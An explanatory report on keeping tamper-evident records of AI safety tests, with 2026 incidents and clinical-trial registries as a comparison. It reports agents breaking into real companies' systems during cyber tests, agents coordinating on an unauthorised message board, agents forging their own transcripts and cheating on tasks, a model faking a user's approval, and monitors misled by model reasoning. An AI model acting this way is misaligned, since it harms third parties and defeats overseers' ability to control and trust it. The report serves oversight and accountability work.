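# Tamper-evident records of AI safety tests and anomaly reports

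## What developers record about AI safety tests, and how a record can mislead

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. They look for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a pathogen, and for unwanted behavior, such as lying or working around restrictions. The company usually runs most of these tests itself. It also keeps the records, interprets the results and chooses what to publish, so everyone else depends on records they neither wrote nor hold. A *tamper-evident* record lets a later reader detect changes or deletions, but it cannot prevent them. It is unsettled how much developers should have to record and how an outsider reading the files a year later could trust them.

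An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. A *run* is one attempt by the model at one task, and a *transcript* is the stored record of a run (inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool use). In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. An *anomaly report* describes unexpected behaviour by a model or system, whether or not harm followed.

### One test, from plan to publication

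On September 1, 2026, the developer Anthropic published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are two configurations of the same model. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. An RNA design test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows most of the records that an evaluation produces.

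Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the task for one of Anthropic's AI safety tests. A participant gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a number reflecting an undisclosed laboratory measurement, and has to predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign, "necessary but insufficient", of whether a model can design novel biological sequences, a skill that could contribute to weapons work. In its plan, Anthropic set two thresholds for a notable result: an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and an average above the best of them.

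Plans change over time, though. Anthropic used to report one prediction score and one design score. It later found that two other measures separate recent models better, and it now reports those too, but still applies its two marks to the old scores. The change seems sensible, and Anthropic disclosed it, but an outsider needs a dated copy of the plan to check that a change like this came before the results.

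The next item in a record is the configuration, meaning the exact set-up of the test. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) and eight attempts. In a second version of the test, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a score means little without such details, and developers often leave them out. McCaslin and colleagues want every developer to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs.

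Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good example of what testing software keeps from a run. According to the *Log Files* page of AISI's Inspect documentation, a log holds the task, the model, the settings, any errors, and every test item with its input, output and score. Logs can reach several gigabytes. To save space, Inspect keeps the conversation but not all of the raw requests and replies, which are the exact data passed between the test software and the model. By default, it saves these only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail, though testers can choose to keep them all.

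Developers also record scores. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1's answers to another company, Dyno, which graded them against the rubric it uses for people. The model passed the lower of Anthropic's two marks on both design and prediction, and one of its runs beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic's published chart of individual runs omits every run that scored below the median human. The caption discloses this, so a careful reader can work out how many runs are missing by counting the dots, though someone with all eight transcripts would not need to.

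Red-team notes are another kind of record. Outside experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Notes like these are hard to replace because testers seldom repeat the exercise. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

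Some of the most useful records concern things nobody planned to test. One of Anthropic's outside partners was evaluating Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched further and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Presumably it could find this only because it had kept the older runs. The partner called the case borderline, and Anthropic rated its severity low.

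The last item developers record is the release decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches top human performers on tasks like the RNA test, but placed it below its threshold for replacing the rare experts a novel biological weapon would require. Anthropic based this largely on the reports of red-teamers, who found few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. An auditor who had the RNA scores but not the red-team notes therefore could not reconstruct the decision. Developers can also decide against release, as Anthropic did when it withheld the earlier Claude Mythos Preview from general availability because its capabilities had jumped so far.

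Very little of this appears in the card. For the section on the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them, and AI models helped review more.

### Six ways a record can mislead

Any of these records can go wrong, through bad faith or through an unlucky default setting.

- Alteration: a tester opens a log, turns a failed answer into a pass and saves the file over the original.
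- Deletion: someone repairs a crashed Inspect log with the option, listed in AISI's *inspect log*, that overwrites the crashed file instead of creating a new one.
- Backdating: a team sees the scores, sets its danger threshold just above them and dates the plan to the month before.
- Never recording: AISI had to fix a bug in Inspect that dropped some events from one task while another task was suppressing its own.
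- Selective disclosure: a developer publishes only the results it got with safeguards switched on, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues warn makes a model look less dangerous than it may prove once someone gets past them.
- Loss by routine expiry: legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a secondary source, puts the retention of business customers' traffic with Anthropic's Mythos-class models at 30 days, so an investigator who asks on day 40 may find nothing.

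Testers sometimes have good reason to change a record, such as correcting scores after finding a bug in a grader. If they edit a score through Inspect's intended function, the log keeps the old value, along with a name and a reason for the change. But AISI also documents how to load a log, change anything in it and write it back to the same location. The edit history therefore helps honest colleagues track each other's corrections, but it would not stop someone who wanted to hide a change. Teams using shared storage can also overwrite earlier logs by accident, so AISI advises users of one such service to give each set of runs its own folder name.

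Selective disclosure is the hardest of the six to judge from outside, partly because developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of a biological test, for example, could help someone who wants to cause harm. In an unusual check on its own selection, Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussion channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment section left out anything important. The model's review described the draft as accurate but expressed reservations about what Anthropic had selected. Staff had grouped the compiler incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and that it considered them less concerning.

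Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it also picked the reviewer, wrote the prompt and chose to publish the answer, and nobody outside the company can look at the two missing observations. More generally, public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers.

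### Unchanged, complete, true

People often confuse three properties of a record. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was written, *completeness* if it contains everything it should, and *truth* if it was accurate when written. Tamper-evidence directly secures only integrity.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file, from a single word to several gigabytes, into a value usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches a given hash.

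A developer can hash a transcript on the day of the test and send the 64-character hash to someone outside the company, without sending the transcript. If the content is easy to guess, the developer adds a secret random value before hashing. A year later, an auditor receives the transcript and hashes it again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that existed when the first hash was sent. If they differ, something has changed, though the auditor cannot tell what from the hash. This also limits backdating, since nobody can send the hash of a plan they haven't written yet. It matters a great deal who holds the hash, because if it is stored in the same folder as the file, anyone who can rewrite the file can also replace the hash with one that matches.

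None of this shows an auditor that the record is complete. Some writers define tamper-evidence more broadly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents that hold special access rights, cites a definition under which gaps must be detectable too. Common techniques can fall short of that. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, includes a log in which hashes link the entries. Its built-in check catches an edited or reordered entry, but accepts a log with the end cut off or an entirely empty one. An outside copy of the latest hash would expose the cut, but not a run that was never logged. An auditor can detect a missing run only by comparing the log with a separate account of what it should contain. If a dated plan lists eight attempts and the log holds seven, the auditor can ask about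 the missing one.

A record can be unaltered and still be wrong. Gray Swan, a security company, tests whether attackers can hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they read. It found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a default setting had changed. The wrong labels affected results in earlier system cards, and Anthropic disclosed and corrected the errors in the September card. Hashing every log on the day would have proved only that nobody had changed the wrong labels afterwards. A fuller transcript might have helped more, since it would have included the reasoning that contradicted the label.

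While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a safety check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Even a complete, unaltered log of that check would contain a false approval.

Even an accurate transcript can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For Mythos 5.2, the next version, Anthropic had a judge model score each transcript from its automated behavioural audit on whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts scored high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic offered little estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

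### Who might change a record, and who reads it later

Staff under pressure to ship are the most obvious people to suspect of altering a record. McCaslin and colleagues worry mainly about honest errors by in-house teams and outside evaluators working to aggressive commercial schedules, but the same deadlines also give people a motive to make a bad result look better. The motive isn't limited to junior staff. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen deliberately manipulated emissions data and testing for its diesel vehicles, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years.

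Outside intruders could also alter the records, and Brundage and colleagues count tampering with sensitive data among the dangers that AI developers already have to guard against. Contractors matter because part of the record is created on their computers. Dyno produced the RNA scores and Gray Swan ran the hijacking tests, so a hash that Anthropic calculates when it receives such results can't show whether they were changed earlier. An AI system with write access to where its test records are stored could change them too.

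Different readers use these records for different purposes. A company's internal auditors check whether staff followed its own safety policy. Regulators check whether the company followed the law, and may see the files only after something has gone wrong. Outside auditors need to see much more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them deep access to non-public material and having them deliver full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with shorter or redacted versions for everyone else. A court will ask who made a record, when they made it, and who has had custody of it since.

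Accident investigators probably need the most detailed records, because they have to reconstruct a sequence of events, including steps that no one flagged because they looked unremarkable at the time. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logs that capture inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans that an agent rejected.

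## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents found in stored transcripts

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests. In these cybersecurity evaluations, a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Developers usually switch off some safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins at the time, and the company found them weeks or months later by searching old transcripts. OpenAI staff saw several warning signs as they happened, but understood them only after going back through the records.

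### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model working by itself through many steps) had broken into its systems. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know at first which model was responsible.

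OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's security staff to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found both the outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could connect the unusual activity to the break-in because the two companies had kept separate records and the details matched. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and explained that the models had been looking for the answers to their test (OpenAI, 2026).

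OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some unauthorized internet access. The board was in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the test machines could reach. Responders traced a June 27 monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took Artifactory offline the next day, preserved its storage and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. Cyber testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

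OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be talking to each other. Others at the company had already seen the board. The July responders might have interpreted the outage differently if someone had filed an anomaly report in May where they would look.

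### Checking OpenAI's transcripts from outside

OpenAI then let outsiders read the transcripts. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

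At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss an agent that helped in a less obvious way. After METR pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the address of the main message board, including some from the first set. To test whether this set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the run each one came from. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had pieces missing, partly because the agents' virtual machines had reset, so the set captured only a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

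METR could run this check only because the agents had accidentally created a separate record of their runs. Each message on the board could be traced back to a run. Most tests leave no such record.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of events matters a lot here because hundreds of agents influenced each other over several days, and a timestamp on each action would have taken very little storage.

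Some agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts. They had obtained their flags by cheating and wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts to see how they had done it. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain at least one entry where the recorded command differs from the one the agent ran. Every case it found was a small trial and easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in deleting or rewriting earlier entries, but it could not rule this out, because its automated search missed some forgeries that the investigators already knew about, and a good enough forgery would leave nothing in the transcript to find. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained administrator access to the cluster that Artifactory ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any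 way that matters.

Hashes stored elsewhere would reveal later changes to the transcripts, but not the forged commands, which were already false when they were recorded. A developer can catch those only with a second log from a machine that the agent cannot control.

### Anthropic's search and the transcripts it missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own stored tests. Anthropic began on Thursday, July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by Friday. It notified the affected organisations the following Monday and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reviewed 141,006 runs.

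All three incidents came from tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it identified the company as real.

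The earliest of these runs dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's storage had held detailed accounts of the break-ins, in some cases for about three months.

The review of 141,006 runs covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried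 to give up seven more times. It also looked for other routes, got into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic had left those transcripts out of the search, apparently because it had no reliable list of which runs had been online. The set-up on file described the environments as sealed, so it didn't help identify those runs. Hashes would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had changed or deleted the transcripts. A register of every run, with the network connection tested instead of assumed, would have been far more useful than hashes.

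It also seems important that Anthropic found the gap while preparing files for someone else. A company that searches its records for its own purposes can stop when it has an answer, but handing them to an outsider forces it to work out what records it has.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, records from training, and the logs of "subagents", helper models that do part of another model's task. Having a model read all of them carefully would have cost too much, so Anthropic searched in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents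 and no others as severe.

This is only partly reassuring. Finding the four known cases is a weak test because the search's designers already knew what those cases looked like, and anything the first scan missed went unread. The second stage also relied on a Claude model to spot misbehaviour by other Claude models.

Anthropic's own experiments show that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran a different monitoring system, also built on a Claude model, on the three July incidents, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. In the internal research model's case, however, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the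 model had not written down the harm it had caused. Developers therefore need to store both reasoning and actions, and should probably also have their monitors read the actions without the reasoning.

### Other testers

On August 4, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cyber test (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time. It has since stopped doing so.

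AISI ran the test itself, so it could disclose what had happened without waiting for the developer. Anthropic published its own assessment of the nine transcripts in October. AISI's figures are also easier to interpret because they come from one evaluation, with nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. Anthropic's July total of six runs out of 141,006 combines many tests and models, so it is a poor measure of how often a model would do this if it had the chance.

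Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. At the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. (The harness is the software that connects a model to its test.) Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. By August 31, the company had partly changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described an operational failure, but added two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic called the behaviour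 misaligned, saying that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and had kept going when this could cause harm.

Anthropic worked from the same transcripts of the three original incidents throughout. In July it largely accepted what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Over the following weeks it used the transcripts for experiments. Researchers can restart a model from any point in a stored transcript and see what it does next. They can also edit the evidence the model sees before restarting it, or interrupt it with a question.

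Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could have known that it was on the real internet. It showed the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real about 1% of the time. Anthropic then restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added more evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. It abandoned that plan only when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

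The internal research model is an even better example of how a summary can mislead. In July, Anthropic said that one reason for its "cautious optimism" was that this model had stopped by itself, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. In September, Anthropic restarted the run many times from the point where the model recognised the company, and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of the re-runs. The July account was accurate, because the model did stop in the original run, but Anthropic now thinks this may have been luck.

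If Anthropic had kept its July report but thrown away the transcripts, an auditor arriving in September would have found a dated, unaltered document in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, and could have done little to challenge it. Smaller errors would also have been harder to catch. On September 10, Anthropic corrected two details in its new account, including the number of neighbouring systems the research model had got into, which it changed from "several" to one.

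The September interpretation may also change. The re-runs start from a transcript in which the model has often already misbehaved, which can push it to continue. In the longer re-runs, another model invents the results of each action. Rewording a question changed the answers. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders and could not check every verdict. It says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Its attempts to look inside the models for unspoken doubts gave only weak results.

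Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic said in July that it could not yet release others without exposing the affected organisations. By September it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review from October, drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

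Re-running a transcript also requires the model that produced it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted researchers' access to it. That is sensible containment, but it left METR unable to query the main model involved. METR could read what the agents had done and written, but it could not re-run the model and change one thing at a time, as Anthropic did.

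### What the stored runs made possible

The stored transcripts helped the victims most immediately. Anthropic has now notified all of them, and at least two had not known that anything had happened. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, the period that legost.in gives for some customer traffic, those from the January and April runs would have been gone before anyone had a reason to look.

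Anthropic could also check its defences against real cases, and found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and that the cyber safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three July incidents. Another safeguard, which screens actions in its coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic also put newer models into the old runs. They mostly behaved better, but in the research model's transcript Claude Opus 5 backed off less often than the original model had.

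OpenAI also re-examined millions of stored runs from earlier training, using monitors it had improved with what it now knew. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Before the attack began, OpenAI already had scores showing that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so many of the agents were apparently stuck on problems with no legitimate solution.

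The stored transcripts did not stop any of the incidents at the time. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs in its four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person alerted in the first hour or two might well have prevented the damage. The repository's own security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, without using Anthropic's records.

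OpenAI's decision to let the June 27 run continue shows that live monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for models probing their test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

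## Clinical trial registries and audit trails

In the 2026 incidents, AI developers decided for themselves which transcripts to search and which findings to publish. Drug companies once had similar freedom with clinical trials, the experiments that test treatments on people. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the one that went well. Over the past three decades, medical journals and governments have developed two protections. A *registry* is a public list of trials, in which researchers enter each trial's plan before they know the results. An *audit trail* is a log of every entry in a trial's data and every later change. Researchers have measured how well registries work, with mixed results.

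### The unpublished paroxetine trials

On June 2, 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. According to CNN/Money's *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil* (2004), he alleged that GSK had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but had published only one. He said the others had failed to show the drug worked and had pointed to a higher risk of suicide. Paxil was not approved to treat depression in children, but doctors could prescribe it to them, and by Spitzer's count they did so two million times in 2002.

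GSK replied that it had given all its paediatric studies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to regulators in other countries. That may well be true, but it would not have helped a doctor deciding what to prescribe. A regulator can have all the results while the people who use the product see only the favourable ones.

GSK settled that August for $2.5 million, less than half a day's sales of Paxil, which was bringing in $533 million a quarter. More importantly, GSK also set up an online trial register as part of the settlement. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) described it as the industry's first comprehensive register of trials. CBS News reported that it would contain summaries of all GSK's studies since December 2000 and that each would stay online for at least ten years. Pharmafile's *GSK settles US antidepressant lawsuit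 with $2.5 million* reported that the register would also show whether GSK had changed a trial's endpoints (the measurements that decide whether a treatment worked) after the trial began.

The 2001 article on the trial that did appear in print, Study 329, concluded that Paxil was safe and effective for 12- to 18-year-olds. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including an allegation that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading article. In 2015, other researchers reanalysed the trial and found the drug ineffective and unsafe in that age group. The journal added its first warning to the article only in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit (Retraction Watch,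 *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

Doctors in 2001 could have learned from a public list of trials that the other studies existed, but not that the published article was wrong. Readers need the original plan, and often the underlying data, to discover that an article is wrong.

### No registration, no publication

In September 2004, the editors of eleven medical journals, all members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, announced a new rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The journals, which included *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. Trials already under way had until September 13 of that year to register.

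The editors had no legal power, but they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted. The rule was also hard to evade because researchers had to decide whether to register a trial before they knew how it would turn out. Anyone who hoped to publish a success therefore had to register trials that might fail.

ICMJE wanted each entry to include a unique number, the treatment and its comparison, the hypothesis, the eligibility rules, the target number of participants, the main dates, the funder and a contact. Each entry also had to define the *primary outcome*, the main measurement for judging the treatment, and any *secondary outcomes*. Most of these fields help later readers detect a particular problem. Readers can use the number to match a paper to its trial, the dates to tell when results should appear, and the target to check whether the researchers stopped early. If the entry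 names deaths after five years as the primary outcome but the paper leads with blood pressure after six months, the researchers need to explain why.

The registry had to be free to read, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, searchable and run by a non-profit body. The only qualifying registry ICMJE knew of was ClinicalTrials.gov, a website of the US National Library of Medicine. The rule exempted studies with other purposes, such as phase 1 trials, which mostly examine how a drug moves through the body and whether it is toxic.

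### The 2007 law and its fines

In 2007, the US Congress made much of this compulsory through section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). The law also required researchers to post results on the registry, whether or not a journal published them. For years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The health department settled most of this with a detailed rule, 42 CFR Part 11, issued in 2016 and effective from January 2017.

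The law covers most controlled trials of drugs and medical devices that FDA regulates, except phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or person that starts and controls the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, which is slightly looser than the journals' rule. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) requires every trial to have exactly one "responsible party", usually the sponsor. Many trials involve several hospitals, a manufacturer and a funder, and each could otherwise assume that another had filed the results. The regulation also bans false or misleading entries.

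Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is when researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out that sponsors must report both favourable and unfavourable results, even if the product never reaches the market. Sponsors can get more time if the product has no approval yet and they certify that they are still developing it, according to the National Library of Medicine (NLM).

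Sponsors can edit their ClinicalTrials.gov entries, but the registry keeps the earlier versions public. If a sponsor replaces the primary outcome halfway through a trial, the old one stays visible with its date. The registry doesn't need hashes or other cryptography for this, because a government library holds the record and sponsors can't change the old versions. Readers have to trust the library, but it has little reason to make any particular drug look good.

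A sponsor that breaks the law first gets a private warning, called a Pre-Notice. If it does nothing, FDA can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the violation. After that, FDA can fine it up to $15,107, plus up to $15,107 for each further day, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. A year's delay on a single trial could cost the sponsor more than $5.5 million.

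### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes what researchers report. It examines trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. It includes only trials that cost more than $500,000 a year because researchers nearly always publish trials that large, so missing papers were unlikely to distort the results.

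This left 55 trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that before registration, researchers could measure many things and then present the most successful one as the trial's primary outcome. They found some support for this in the 25 later trials, 12 of which reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to pick the primary outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

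Registration should not be credited with the whole drop from 57% to 8%, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause. Every trial from 2000 onwards was registered and no earlier trial was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. They found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show an extra benefit, and NHLBI had become more involved in designing trials.

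Their tables suggest two further reasons for caution. About half of the earlier trials, but only about four of the 25 later ones, had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can shift more easily than deaths or heart attacks. Also, 18 of the later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so many of these researchers must have registered long after planning their trials, and in some cases probably after enrolling patients. Registration may still have tied them to an outcome before they saw the final results, but the comparison isn't a clean test of fixing a plan in advance.

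### Switched outcomes

Registration can work only if somebody compares the paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a public protocol (the full written plan) from before the trial began. If there was none, they used the last archived version of the registry entry from before the start. Then they checked whether the paper reported every planned outcome and whether it added new ones. They counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it.

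Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and only 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new, an average of more than five per trial.

A switch between outcomes can look small, as one hepatitis C trial shows. The researchers had planned to report whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The paper instead reported the result from the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. These outcomes differ because a patient can appear free of the virus during treatment and relapse once it stops. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* treated the two as equivalent when they disputed the finding.

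Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Four of the five journals had announced the registration rule in 2004, but they were not reliably checking papers against the registered plans.

Some objections from editors were reasonable. At *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that changing them isn't necessarily bad science. This is true, but the reporting standard Goldacre and colleagues applied allows changes as long as the paper declares them. Editors also complained that registry entries can be vague or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries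 and a protocol. Readers can't tell which plan counts if a researcher can deposit several.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* also said that any interested reader could compare the documents and see the discrepancies. Checking one trial took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours, and very few readers will do that. The team did not judge motives or whether the switches made treatments look better, but it showed that public, dated plans do not prevent switching by themselves, even at the most prestigious journals.

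### Missing results and missing fines

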